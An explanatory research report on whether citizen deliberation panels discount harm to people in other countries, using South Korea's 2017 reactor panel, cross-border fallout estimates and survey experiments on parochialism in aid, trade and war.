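# Whether deliberating citizens discount harms to people in other countries

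## What would it mean for a citizen panel to discount harm abroad?

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble a population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgment. Most mini-publics draw their members from a single country, but the policies they judge often affect people in others. If members care less about harm to people abroad, or never hear of it, they may approve something those people would have good reason to refuse. This concern applies to climate policy, war and trade, and also to a national AI panel, a mini-public from one country that judges what risk from advanced AI is acceptable. An AI system approved in one country could cause a disaster that spreads to others.

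South Korea put a roughly similar choice to a citizen panel in 2017. President Moon Jae-in had suspended work on two reactors, Shin Kori 5 and 6, which were then 28.8 percent built. After an outcry over the money already spent, he asked the panel to recommend whether to finish them. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of such exercises, 59.5 percent of the 471 members voted to finish the reactors, and Moon accepted the result. World Nuclear News' *Third unit at Korea's Saeul plant starts up* reports that the first of the two, since renamed Saeul 3, has started up.

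South Korea keeps the electricity, the jobs and the rescued investment, but people in other countries share the danger. Kang, Alemayehu and colleagues (2017), in *An Analysis of a Hypothetical Release of Cesium-137*, modelled a fire in the pool that holds used fuel at Kori 3, an older reactor nearby. They simulated the release using the region's actual weather on the first day of each month of 2015, and counted the people living where contamination would exceed roughly the level at which Japan evacuated residents after Fukushima. On average, 5.4 million people in South Korea would have to leave their homes, along with 7.9 million in Japan, 1.1 million in North Korea and 0.7 million in China. People outside South Korea make up 9.7 million of the 15.1 million total, or about 64 percent.

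These figures estimate the size of a severe accident, not its probability. They also don't describe the new reactors the panel was considering. Kang and colleagues picked Kori 3 because its pool held more used fuel than any other of its type in the country, whereas a new reactor starts with none. Still, the danger to Japan had been publicly reported. The Japan Times (2017) published the worst case, 28.3 million Japanese evacuees, in May, almost four months before the panel began its work. The issue has since come up again. In October 2026 the Korean regulator cleared Kori 3 to run for ten more years, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea's Kori 3 and 4 set for restarts in 2027* (2026). The same month, the government launched a new committee that will ask a citizens' panel about building reactors, as Seoul Shinmun's *‘원전 건설’ 시민 인식 변화 듣는다...제12차 전기본 공론화위 출범* (2026) reports.

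### The foreign weight

We can measure how much panel members discount harm to foreigners with the foreign weight, w. This is the value a person gives to a harm to a foreigner as a fraction of the value she gives to the same harm to a compatriot. Suppose a South Korean can save either one compatriot or n foreigners, and at some n she values the two options equally. Then 1 = n × w, so w = 1/n. If n is 1, w is 1 and nationality makes no difference to her. If n is 2, w is 0.5, and if n is 10, w is 0.1. Someone who would save the compatriot over any number of foreigners has a w of 0.

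The weight changes how large the same accident looks. Counted in compatriots, the average Kori 3 fire displaces 5.4 + 9.7w million people:

| Foreigners who balance one compatriot (n) | Foreign weight (w) | Displaced people, counted in compatriots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15.1 million |
| 2 | 0.5 | 10.3 million |
| 10 | 0.1 | 6.4 million |
| no number is enough | 0 | 5.4 million |

A panel with a weight of 0.1 would count well under half of the accident's total harm and weigh that against benefits it counted in full. The formula assumes that the tenth foreigner harmed counts as much as the first, but real people may not weigh them equally. The formula also only describes how a panel weighs harm abroad, not whether a weight below 1 is a moral mistake.

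### Four reasons a panel may neglect foreigners

At least four things could lead a panel to vote as though w were 0.1, so its members do not necessarily think a Japanese family's home is worth a tenth as much as a Korean family's.

Panel members may simply value foreigners less. Mutz and Kim (2021), in *Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, ran a survey experiment that varied whether Americans, their trading partners or both would gain or lose from a trade policy. Americans chose the policies that did best for Americans over those with the largest total gain, and the tendency was stronger among people who thought Americans more deserving. This is parochialism, which means favouring one's own country when its interests conflict with those of outsiders. Where parochialism determines how members vote, a better briefing book will probably do little. What they care about would have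 to change, perhaps through a new argument or a conversation with the people at risk.

Alternatively, the members may not know the facts. A Korean who has never heard of the evacuation figures for Japan cannot weigh them, however generous she is. A deliberative poll on American foreign policy, held in Philadelphia, shows how much a single fact might matter. Brady, Fishkin and Luskin (2003), in *Informed Public Opinion About Foreign Policy*, report that the share of participants who knew that foreign aid takes less than 1 percent of the US budget rose from 19 to 64 percent, while support for increasing aid rose from 20 to 53 percent. They attribute the rise in support to the rise in knowledge. The fact that both rose together does not prove this, but if they are right, a majority could come to support more aid without any participant caring more about foreigners. Organisers can easily address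 this lack of knowledge by including the foreign harm in the briefing.

A third possibility is that the members think their job requires them to judge for the nation. Baron, Ritov and Greene (2013), in *The Duty to Support Nationalistic Policies*, found that citizens feel a duty to support policies that benefit their nation even when they think the consequences are worse overall, counting outsiders. Their subjects also expected to act on this duty. So a person can privately hold a w of 1 and vote with a much lower one. Earlier web studies by Baron (2012), in *The ‘culture of honor’ in citizens’ concepts of their duty as voters*, found some support for the explanation that these people think the nation gave them the vote to advance its interests, and that using it otherwise would be a betrayal.

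A mini-public could easily strengthen that feeling. Organisers tell the members of a deliberative poll that they represent the wider public, in the hope that they will look past their private interests, and that public is normally the national one. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* quotes Moon thanking the Korean panel for choosing "on behalf of the people". Organisers can change the remit, which is the question and terms of reference they give the panel. The Norwegian assembly that met in 2025 to discuss the country's oil fund had a very different remit. It was asked how Norway could use its wealth "to the benefit of the world, ourselves and future generations", according to Equality by Lot's *The Citizen Assembly for Norway’s Future* (2025), so considering foreigners was clearly part of its job.

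Lastly, a member may not grasp how many people would be harmed. If she values each Japanese evacuee fully but reacts to 7.9 million of them as she would to 790,000, her vote will look like that of someone with a w of 0.1. Insensitivity to large numbers can also make her underestimate harm at home, so it works against foreigners in particular only when they are the larger group or when distance makes their numbers feel vaguer. Moral argument won't help, because she already agrees with it. She needs the figures in a form she can use, for instance that about two foreigners would lose their homes for every South Korean who did.

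### Why the vote does not show the reason

The Korean result is compatible with all of these explanations, and also with no discount at all. A member who gave every Japanese evacuee full weight could still have voted to build if she thought a fire unlikely enough. Observers at the time gave reasons unrelated to people abroad. The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, an essay by a disappointed opponent of the reactors, attributes the result to reluctance to waste the money already spent, sympathy for workers whose livelihoods depended on the project, and a questionnaire that let members support both finishing the two reactors and retreating from nuclear power. Many evidently supported both, since 53.2 percent wanted less nuclear power in the long run.

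The form of the ballot can make a group look more or less parochial. Baron, Altman and Kroll (2005), in *Approval voting and parochialism*, gave people three hypothetical proposals, one that helped their own group, one that helped another group, and a compromise that helped both. When people had a single vote, most backed the proposal for their own group, although it hurt the other group more than it helped theirs. When they could approve two proposals, they tended to add the compromise, which became more likely to win even though their values had presumably not changed.

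To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to question panel members individually. They can ask members how many foreigners they would count as equal to one compatriot, and test whether they know who lives downwind. They can also ask which outcome is better overall and, separately, which one members ought to vote for, because Baron, Ritov and Greene found a gap between the two answers. They can give different members different death tolls and see whether their answers change.

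### How the two main kinds of panel work

A deliberative poll is a mini-public of a few hundred people who answer the same questionnaire before and after they deliberate. The political scientist James Fishkin devised it in 1988, and organisers have since held more than 150 in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, by the count in Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling®* (2009) describes the usual procedure, which the Koreans followed with some additions:

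1. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite people to take part, usually for pay. The Korean committee surveyed 20,000 people, found 5,981 who were willing, and drew 500 of them at random within groups defined by sex, age and opinion on the reactors.
2. Participants receive balanced briefing materials. In Korea these were a 70-page book, with a chapter from each side, and eleven video lectures.
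3. They discuss the issue in small groups with moderators. The Koreans met for three days in groups of nine or ten, an hour at a time, and many complained that an hour was too short.
4. Each group settles on questions, which competing experts answer before the whole panel.
5. Everyone fills in the questionnaire again, and the organisers compare the answers.

A poll that asks the same people the same questions twice can detect a change in their concern for foreigners if the questionnaire mentions them. The Korean poll seems to have been of little use for this. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, examined the six considerations that members rated for importance (safety, stability of supply, supply cost, regional and national industry, electricity rates, and the environment), none of which names people abroad. Members rated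 safety 6.7 out of 7, but the rating doesn't show whose safety they had in mind. The number of undecided members did fall, from about 130 at the start of the three days to about 13 at the end. Members also showed concern for other people, at least those near the plant. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, single out the members' wish that the government look after local residents as an unexpected result of the final survey.

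Some polls add a questionnaire on arrival, after the reading and before the discussion. Japan did this in 2012, when 285 citizens considered the country's energy policy after Fukushima. Support for giving up nuclear power began at 32.6 percent and had already risen once participants had the briefing materials, according to PA Times' *Energy Solutions*. If concern for foreigners rises after the reading alone, participants likely lacked facts before, whereas a rise only in the small groups may mean that members persuaded one another. The test is imperfect because people who know they are about to deliberate also start following the news.

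Panels need not move the same way, even on one subject. Matsui (2020) compared the Japanese and Korean polls on nuclear power. After deliberation, support for abolishing nuclear power rose markedly in Japan, while participants in Korea supported finishing the reactors.

A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and slower, with 50 to 200 people meeting over weeks or months. Its members are also chosen by lot, hear from experts and talk in groups, but they then draft their own recommendations and vote on them. Norway's assembly had 56 members and met between January and May 2025 at the invitation of seven non-profit organisations, according to Future Assembly's *The Citizens Assembly for Norway’s Future*. At least 75 percent of the members supported each of 19 proposals. The published report also includes a few proposals that won smaller majorities, and some minority opinions.

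A panel's agreed text can show what a questionnaire would miss, such as the reasons members give and whether they bring up people abroad without prompting. It is much weaker evidence that members changed their minds, because it doesn't show individual views and, without a survey at the outset, there is nothing to compare it with. Reuters' *How should Norway spend its cash?* (2025) reported that the Norwegian panel wanted the oil fund to put more money into global problems and accept that returns might be lower. That is a striking request from a national panel, but the members may have arrived with that view, and their remit already included instructions to think about the world.

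### Why a control group is needed

Opinion also changes for reasons unrelated to the panel. In a hypothetical case, the share of participants willing to make a sacrifice at home to spare foreigners a risk rises from 40 percent before the weekend to 55 percent after it. If a disaster abroad is in the news during the same period, and the share among people who did not take part rises from 40 to 50 percent, deliberation accounts for about 5 of the 15 points. The American poll of January 2003 took place as the country argued over invading Iraq, so its organisers surveyed a separate sample of citizens who did not deliberate.

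A control group has to resemble the participants at the outset. That is hard when participants volunteer, as the Koreans did. Fewer than a third of those surveyed were willing to come, and people who give up a weekend to discuss policy may be easier to persuade than those who decline. The cleanest design randomly assigns willing people either to attend or to serve as controls.

Even then, participants may behave differently because they know they are being studied, as the pollster Everett Ladd objected. Psychologists call this the Hawthorne effect. People might profess more concern for distant strangers in front of a television camera than they feel. A control group that stays at home cannot rule this out, but a second panel that discussed an unrelated topic in front of the same cameras could.

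### What attitudes to immigrants, aid and war can stand in for

Much of the available evidence comes from surveys and panels about immigrants, aid recipients and victims of war. These groups are proxies for the people this report is about, those on whom a country imposes a risk for its own benefit, and each group differs from them in a different way.

Many people think they owe strangers little help but have no right to endanger them, so a low willingness to pay for aid may understate the weight they would give to harm they caused themselves. Support for aid may also rise simply because people learn what it costs. Because immigrants live in the country or want to, views about them mix concern for their welfare with worries about wages, culture and public services. Natives may also warm to immigrants by meeting some, but they will not meet the several million people downwind of a reactor fire.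 War victims are usually visible, and people often take sides over who is to blame. The victims of a reactor fire or a failed AI system would be anonymous until the disaster happened, and would have done nothing to cause it.

A second Korean case shows the gap clearly. In 2011 a deliberative poll on unification asked South Koreans about continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue. Support rose from 43 to 78 percent, one of the larger shifts that Stanford University lists. A fire at Kori 3 would also drive an average of 1.1 million North Koreans from their homes, but the poll did not ask participants how many North Korean homes they would put at risk to supply Seoul with electricity. Someone who supports aid may well object to exposing North Koreans to fallout, but she might also never connect the two issues, or might see aid as a step towards a unification that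 she thinks would benefit the South.

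## How much less weight do people give foreigners before they deliberate?

To tell whether deliberation changes the weight people give foreigners, we need to know roughly what that weight is before any briefing or discussion. In both surveys and experiments about money, people favour compatriots on average, though many people don't and the average gap is often small. On harm, nearly everyone says that a foreigner's suffering is as bad as a compatriot's, but researchers have rarely asked anyone to give something up for that belief.

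### Cooperation with foreigners

In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) had 18,411 people in 42 nations play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player starts with 10 units of money and decides how many to pass to a partner, who has the same choice. Every unit passed doubles in value. If both pass everything, each ends with 20, and if both keep everything, each ends with 10. But whatever the partner does, a player earns more by keeping her own units, so passing them means giving up money and hoping the partner does the same.

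Each participant made twelve decisions, each with a new partner. Four partners were from the participant's own nation, four were from another nation, and four had no stated nationality. Participants passed about 41 percent of their units on average, and they passed more to compatriots than to the others. The difference was small, at 0.22 standard deviations. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen gift to a compatriot would be larger than a randomly chosen gift to someone else about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if nationality made no difference.

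This small gap was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 nations and was in the same direction in the other three. It ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, but people within a nation differed from one another much more than nations did.

The partners of unstated nationality help distinguish favouritism from hostility, because a player who disliked foreigners would pass less to a known foreigner than to someone who could be from anywhere. Romano and colleagues concluded that the gap came from favouring compatriots, not from hostility towards foreigners. When they told players that some of their choices would appear online under a pseudonym, players gave more to everyone, but the gap between compatriots and others stayed about the same. This slightly eases the worry that panel members only pretend to care about foreigners when others are watching.

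Still, we can't estimate w from this game. Players expected compatriots to pass them more, and this expectation was correlated with the favouritism. Someone who valued everyone equally might still pass less to a partner she expected to keep everything. Players also had no way to hurt anyone, and Romano and colleagues warn that the game may be a poor setting for studying the wish to harm outsiders, but a panel that approves a dangerous reactor for its electricity has no such wish.

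In *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism* (Liu, Choi and colleagues, 2023), people who identified more with all humanity and were more open to other cultures favored their compatriots less. The study used questionnaires about these traits to sort about 11,000 people in China, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and the United States into high, medium and low scorers. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, low scorers passed 50.8 percent of their money to compatriots and 44.8 percent to outsiders. High scorers passed 58.7 and 56.0 percent, so they were more generous to both groups, and their gap was under 3 percentage points instead of 6. A gap of similar size appeared when people played the game months after answering the questionnaires.

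This matters for recruitment, since a panel that attracted mostly high scorers would start out less parochial than the public. But the three profiles accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in favouritism, so the questionnaires are little help in predicting how any particular person will behave.

In some settings the gap disappears. Online surveys in the United States, South Africa and Switzerland in 2016 and 2017 asked people to imagine handing money to a stranger who might return some of it. Respondents trusted foreign nationals as readily as compatriots, and were just as willing to repay a foreigner who had trusted them. However, all the foreigners in these stories lived in the respondent's own country, and the stories described their hobbies and families. People downwind of a reactor fire would be much more distant and anonymous.

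### Splitting money between a compatriot and a foreigner

A question comes closer to measuring w when the respondent has nothing to gain from the answer. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, asked such a question of about 64,000 people in 60 countries through the 2020 Gallup World Poll. Respondents imagined dividing all of $1,000, adjusted for local incomes, between a random stranger from their own country and a random stranger from anywhere in the world. The two strangers had the same standard of living, so poverty was no reason to favour the foreigner.

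On average across countries, the foreigner got 37.5 percent. The national averages had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so most would lie between about 32 and 43 percent. To turn a split into a weight, Cappelen and colleagues assume that a respondent attaches a weight to each recipient and divides the money to do the most weighted good. She keeps shifting dollars until the last one does equal good on either side. If u′(x) is the value of an extra dollar to someone who has received x dollars, the best split satisfies

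w = u′(compatriot's share) / u′(foreigner's share).

If u is logarithmic, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who has received twice as much, and w is the foreigner's share divided by the compatriot's, or 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6. At that weight, five foreigners count as much as three compatriots, and the average Kori 3 fire would count as displacing 11.2 million compatriots instead of 15.1 million.

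The 0.6 depends heavily on the assumption about u, though. If the value of an extra dollar falls as x to the power of −γ, then w is 0.6 to the power of γ, and the same split is compatible with very different weights:

| How quickly extra dollars lose value (γ) | Foreign weight implied by a 37.5 percent share |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.36 |

If extra dollars never lost value, someone with a w of 0.99 would give the compatriot everything. The split therefore reflects both concern for foreigners and a preference for even shares. That preference has no obvious counterpart when people decide whose homes to put at risk. So 0.6 is a reasonable first guess for money, but I wouldn't apply it to deaths or evacuations without other evidence.

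The average also doesn't show how much people differ. A mean of 37.5 percent could arise if three-quarters of people split the money evenly and a quarter gave the foreigner nothing. The actual responses were less extreme. Across all the questions in the survey, which also asked people to choose between strangers and their family, friends or neighbours, half of the decisions were even splits and 15 percent gave everything to the closer person. On a panel that decides by majority, the median member matters more than the average, and her w may be well above 0.6. Nationality is also a poor guide to who will be generous, since differences between countries explain only 8.4 percent of the variation in people's overall scores.

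People seem to think this favouritism is right. Cappelen and colleagues asked a random half of respondents to do what they considered morally right, and the average share for the closer person fell by only 0.6 points, from 63.4 percent. Asking some of them to assume both recipients were equally good people made no significant difference either. This doesn't quite fit Mutz and Kim's finding that Americans who thought their compatriots more deserving were more parochial about trade. Perhaps deservingness matters more when people think about trading partners they see as rivals. Either way, reminding a panel to be moral would probably not raise w by much.

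The estimated share for foreigners is probably slightly too low. Some respondents gave strangers more than half the money throughout, and Cappelen and colleagues reversed the answers of 6.8 percent of the sample because they had evidence that many such answers were recorded backwards. Some of the reversed answers may have been correct as recorded.

### Donations of real money

Cattaneo, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Out-group penalties in refugee assistance*, gave 4,087 Italians one euro each and let them donate any part of it. Each participant's donation went to one randomly chosen group: Italian victims of violence, refugees from Ukraine or refugees from African countries at war. Italians received 13 to 17 percent more than the refugees, so each refugee group received roughly 85 to 88 cents for every euro that went to Italians. The gap came almost entirely from people without a college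 degree, and left-leaning respondents showed no gap.

Ukrainians and Africans received similar totals, but donors also chose how much to give in cash and how much in kind. Italians got 26 percent of their donations in cash, and the share for Africans was 4 to 5 percentage points lower. People who refused to give cash were more likely to expect the recipients to spend it on alcohol, cigarettes or drugs. Some of the difference in treatment therefore reflects mistrust about spending, which has little bearing on a reactor fire, where nobody has to trust evacuees with money.

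The discount here looks milder than in the universalism survey, possibly because each Italian saw only one group and never had to choose between a compatriot and a foreigner. When two people compete for the same money and differ only in nationality, nationality is the only basis for choosing between them. A panel that weighs a national benefit against a foreign harm is closer to making that direct choice, as long as someone tells the panel about the harm.

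Who the outsiders are can matter more than the fact that they are outsiders. *Fundraising for Stigmatized Groups* describes a text-message campaign for school lunches in Greece, in which asking for help for a "Greek child" raised no more than asking for help for a "child". Asking for help for a Roma child halved donations, and an appeal to fundamental rights did not close the gap. The Roma are an ethnic minority, not a foreign nation, so the study doesn't measure w, but it suggests that a panel might discount harm to a despised neighbour more than harm to foreigners in general.

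### Support for sending money abroad

People appear much more generous in recent policy surveys. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch's *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (2025) reports strong majority support across 20 countries for a global carbon price that would fund an equal cash payment to every person. Such a scheme would cost the average person in a rich country money, but in surveys of 8,000 people, Fabre and colleagues found that three-quarters of Europeans and half of Americans supported it while understanding what it would cost them. Those surveys date from January to April 2023, according to their *International Attitudes Toward Global Policies* (2023).

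More recently, Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, surveyed 12,001 people in eleven rich countries, including Japan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and still found support. Among those who were not indifferent, 81 percent accepted a 2 percent tax on billionaires' wealth, and at least 70 percent accepted that rich countries should give 0.7 percent of their output in aid. Only billionaires would pay the tax, so accepting it costs most respondents nothing. A better test is a task in which people designed their own worldwide redistribution of income. Nearly half chose one that would make them poorer, although they knew it would not happen.

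Another task suggests that, despite these answers, people do not weigh foreigners equally. Fabre asked people to divide the revenue from a global wealth tax among five uses. On average, they gave 17.5 percent, slightly less than an even fifth, to public services in low-income countries. But output per person, adjusted for prices, is 28 times higher in rich countries than in low-income ones, so an extra dollar should do far more good in the poorer countries. Someone with a w of 1 who took this into account would presumably send much more than a fifth abroad. The universalism survey avoids this complication by making both recipients equally well off.

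Fabre also asked people which group they advocate for when they vote. About 45 percent chose all humans, or humans and animals, while 32 percent chose their fellow citizens. This is compatible with the sense of national duty that Baron and colleagues found, since people may like to say they vote for humanity and still side with their nation when the interests of the two conflict on a particular policy.

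Two further findings are less encouraging for a panel. When Fabre asked open questions about people's worries and neglected issues, they talked about the cost of living, and almost nobody brought up global inequality. People who would accept a sacrifice for foreigners may therefore never raise the subject unless the organisers do. Support can also weaken under criticism, which a panel will hear if it hears both sides. In an experiment by Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, a made-up negative media campaign cut support for the climate scheme by 11 points. A drop of that size would still leave a majority for the most popular policies, but not for the climate scheme in the United States.

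These surveys are mostly about help, and people in rich countries were more reluctant to accept responsibility for harm. Most agreed that helping countries in need is right, but only a minority thought their countries had a historical responsibility to do so, and there was no majority for reparations for slavery and colonisation. This counts against the hope that people will automatically do more for foreigners whom their own country has hurt. They may dispute that their country hurt them, or that they should answer for what earlier generations did. Neither reason would apply to a panel deciding on a future risk.

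### Harm to foreigners

Generosity with money need not predict how people treat harm. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* (Hruschka and Henrich, 2013) lists favouring one's own group and feeling permitted to harm outsiders as separate forms of parochialism. It cites a comparison of 186 small-scale societies in which hostility to other groups was unrelated to how strongly people belonged to their own group.

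The best-known attempt to measure the two attitudes side by side is *Cosmopolitan morality trades off in-group for the world, separating benefits and protection* (Bai, Gauri and Fiske, 2021). The researchers surveyed 5,772 people in China, Colombia, Germany, Guatemala, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and the answers fell into two clusters in every country.

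Five statements concern sharing benefits. One is that citizens should "accept a reduction in their standard of living" if this increases global equality. The average rating was 3.39, and 46 percent of people scored above the midpoint of 3.5, on the cosmopolitan side. Americans scored lowest, at 2.93, and Spaniards highest, at 4.01.

The other four statements concern protection from harm. One is that it is "as bad when terrorist attacks happen elsewhere" as when they happen at home. Another is that it is as bad when our own military accidentally kills foreign civilians as when a foreign military kills our civilians. The average score on these four was 5.27, and 95 percent of people scored on the cosmopolitan side. Even in Japan, the lowest-scoring country, the average was 4.55.

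Respondents can agree that a foreign death is as bad as a domestic one without giving anything up, so this may not mean that a panel hardly discounts harm abroad. Three of the five benefit statements explicitly call for citizens to lower their standard of living, whereas none of the harm statements mentions a sacrifice. A South Korean can sincerely believe that losing a home is as bad for a Japanese family as for a Korean one, and still vote for the reactor because she wants cheap electricity. The gap between 46 and 95 percent may therefore be due as much to the sacrifice of living standards as to the difference between benefits and harms.

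Researchers could separate the two by moving the sacrifice from the statement about poverty to the one about harm. That would take two questions that are not among the nine statements. The first is whether citizens should accept a lower standard of living to avoid endangering foreigners, and the second is whether poverty abroad is as bad as poverty at home. If agreement with the first stayed near 95 percent, people really would treat harm differently.

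Bai and colleagues checked whether the two attitudes predict other choices. For each extra point on the benefits scale, people gave 4 percent more of a real dollar to an international education charity over its national counterpart, compared with 1 percent for each point on the harm scale. The harm scale better predicted who would refuse to push an immigrant off a bridge to stop a trolley about to kill five citizens. It also predicted support for boycotting companies that exploit weaker safety standards abroad and for cutting the country's carbon emissions. The last two are closest to a panel's decision because both involve people restraining their own side. But they are still opinions, and Bai and colleagues say they tested no real decisions to harm anyone, for ethical reasons.

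It is also hard to say what counts as a benefit and what counts as protection. In two small experiments during the pandemic, each with 100 Americans, people could back a petition to supply either the world or America. Those who scored high on benefits favoured supplying the world with masks, and those who scored high on protection favoured supplying it with vaccines. Bai and colleagues interpret masks as a benefit and vaccines as protection, but they chose this interpretation after a preliminary survey had shown the pattern, and one could easily argue the reverse. They expect that the framing of a policy determines which attitude people apply. If so, a panel might respond differently to a reactor described as a source of jobs at home than to one described as a danger to Japan, even if the reactor were the same.

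Another experiment suggests that people's willingness to give abroad can shift easily. Bai and colleagues had 1,162 Americans read sentences that earlier participants had written to explain their donations. One group read cosmopolitan sentences, such as ones about the need for education worldwide, and the other read patriotic ones, such as variations on "We need to help our own country first." Both groups wrote down pros and cons or a personal story for each sentence, then divided a dollar between national and international charities. The cosmopolitan group gave 50 percent to the international charities and the patriotic group gave 38 percent.

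Earlier participants had given 35.7 percent without reading anything, close to the 37.5 percent that went to the foreigner in the universalism survey. So the patriotic sentences may have added little to what people were already thinking, while the cosmopolitan ones brought the world to mind. Bai and colleagues say the sentences made ideas accessible rather than persuading people, but several of the sentences give reasons, and people may have found those convincing. Either explanation would matter to whoever writes a briefing book. The researchers measured donations straight away, so the effect may not last. They did not test it on harm because agreement there was already near its maximum.

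### The baseline for benefits and for harms

For benefits, a panel of ordinary citizens probably starts with an average w of around 0.6, though anything from about 0.35 to 0.8 would fit the same answers. Many members will start at 1 and some close to 0.

People nearly everywhere say they give harms to foreigners a weight close to 1, but the weight they would act on is unknown. It could be higher than for benefits if people feel more obliged not to endanger strangers than to help them, or lower if members stand to gain from the risk and never picture those who bear it. Questions about terrorist attacks and hostages can't settle this because answering them requires no sacrifice, although experiments on choices about mass death at least make people choose who lives.

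## Do people still discount foreigners when many would die?

Nearly everyone agrees that a foreign death is as bad as a domestic one, but agreeing requires no sacrifice. Survey experiments about war test this belief by making people choose between foreign lives and their own country's interests. Many Americans in these experiments accept a large number of foreign deaths to prevent a much smaller number of American ones. Their choices also depend on the setting and the wording of the question, so the results don't directly measure how much weight they give foreign lives.

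The experiment in *Weighing Lives in War* described a fictional American military operation in Afghanistan. Respondents were more willing to accept civilian deaths as a side effect of destroying an important target if the civilians were foreign. They were also less willing to risk American soldiers to protect foreign civilians than to protect American ones. People who thought especially well of the United States compared with other nations accepted more foreign deaths.

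Respondents accepted more deaths among Afghans than among citizens of a neutral country such as India, so being foreign was only part of the reason Afghan deaths were discounted. Perhaps respondents associated Afghan civilians with the enemy. The people downwind of a reactor fire are more like the Indians in this respect, so the Afghan results probably overstate how much a panel would discount harm to those people.

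Many respondents valued compatriots much more highly than foreigners even though they recognised that doing so is morally problematic. This helps explain how 95 percent of people in the survey by Bai and colleagues could take the cosmopolitan side on harm.

### Killing Iranian civilians to save American soldiers

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, recreated President Truman's 1945 choice with a modern enemy. In July 2015 they gave a representative sample of Americans a made-up news story (summarised in Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons*, 2017). In the story, Iran responds to American sanctions by attacking a US warship in the Persian Gulf, and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to march on Tehran, losing about 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war.

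Some respondents read about a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 56 percent of them preferred it to the ground war. Others read about a conventional strike with the same death toll, and 67 percent preferred it, as Sagan and Valentino recall in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later debate with their critics. So people had some aversion to nuclear weapons, but most in both groups were willing to kill civilians.

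The ground war became the more popular option only when the nuclear strike would kill 2 million, according to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs. Even then, just over 59 percent said they would support a president who ordered the strike, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. Some people would evidently back a decision they wouldn't have made themselves. A mini-public recommends what to do before anyone has decided, so the lower figures, for which option people preferred, are the better guide to how it would vote.

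Suppose a respondent counted only the lives mentioned in the question and valued each Iranian life at w American lives. She would prefer the smaller strike, which would save 20,000 American soldiers and kill 100,000 Iranians, only if w were below 0.2. She would prefer the larger strike only if w were below 0.01. People's splits of money suggested a w of about 0.6. At that value, 100,000 Iranian deaths would count as much as 60,000 American deaths, three times the number of soldiers saved, so she would reject both strikes.

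But respondents were thinking about more than the number of lives. A large majority of those who favoured a nuclear strike said the Iranian people were partly to blame for the attack because they had not overthrown their government. Some may also have assumed that a ground war would kill many Iranians anyway.

### What happens when the question changes

The 2015 respondents had to pick one of two terrible options, and the news story never mentioned law or morality. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated the choice between 20,000 soldiers and 100,000 civilians with 2,500 Americans and varied both features. OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* gives their main results:

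| How Carpenter and Montgomery asked | Share choosing the strike |
|---|---|
| Forced choice, as in 2015 | 57 percent |
| Forced choice, after a question about the ethics of attacking civilians | 46 percent |
| Free answer to what the respondent would do as president | 34 percent |

In Carpenter and Montgomery's study, first asking people a single question about ethics, without giving them any argument, reduced support for the strike by 11 points. About 80 percent of those asked agreed that it is always wrong to attack civilians, yet 46 percent of the group went on to choose the strike. Even if everyone who disagreed or was unsure chose it, at least 26 percent of the group must have called such attacks always wrong and then chosen one.

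Of the people who knew that attacking civilians is illegal, 45 percent chose the strike, compared with 72 percent of those who got the law wrong. Knowing the law may have reduced support for the strike, or people who wanted to bomb the city may have persuaded themselves that it was legal. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020), in *Breaking Bad?*, found evidence for the second explanation. Respondents were much more likely to call the bombing of civilians legal if they had already considered the Iran story, according to UMass Amherst's summary of the work. They also found that telling people the results of earlier surveys can inflate support for war crimes, so a panel's briefing book should probably leave out what the public thinks.

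The free answers are harder to interpret. Nearly half of these respondents rejected both options and proposed something else, such as negotiation, withdrawal or attacks on military targets only. A citizens' assembly that drafts its own recommendations could do the same, but a panel with a yes-or-no ballot could not. We can't tell from these respondents' answers how they would weigh the lives if they had to choose one of the two options. The 34 percent therefore shows that fewer people want to kill civilians than the forced choice implies, but not that the others have a high w.

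### Results from other countries

Americans are not unusual in their willingness to use nuclear weapons or target civilians. *Kettles of Hawks*, by Dill, Sagan and Valentino, reports a survey experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to do either, the British were the least, and the French and Americans were about equal. In all four countries, a majority or near majority would use nuclear weapons if they worked better than conventional ones, but support fell as civilian deaths rose. People who gave more priority to compatriots, or who believed more strongly in retribution, answered differently, so parochialism seems to be only part of the explanation.

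A separate comparison, *Inconstant Care*, found Israelis more inclined than Americans or Britons to protect their own forces at the expense of foreign civilians. Israelis were more nationalistic on average, and less likely to think their soldiers had consented to risk their lives. If consent matters this much, it should lead people to give more weight to foreigners in the reactor case, because South Koreans arguably accepted the danger through their government and a citizen panel, while the Japanese were not asked.

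Most people do not ignore foreigners completely. According to *Not Just a War Theory*, most Americans would risk some soldiers' deaths to avoid a larger number of foreign civilian deaths, although they remain heavily biased towards the soldiers. We would expect this from people whose w is well below 1 but above 0.

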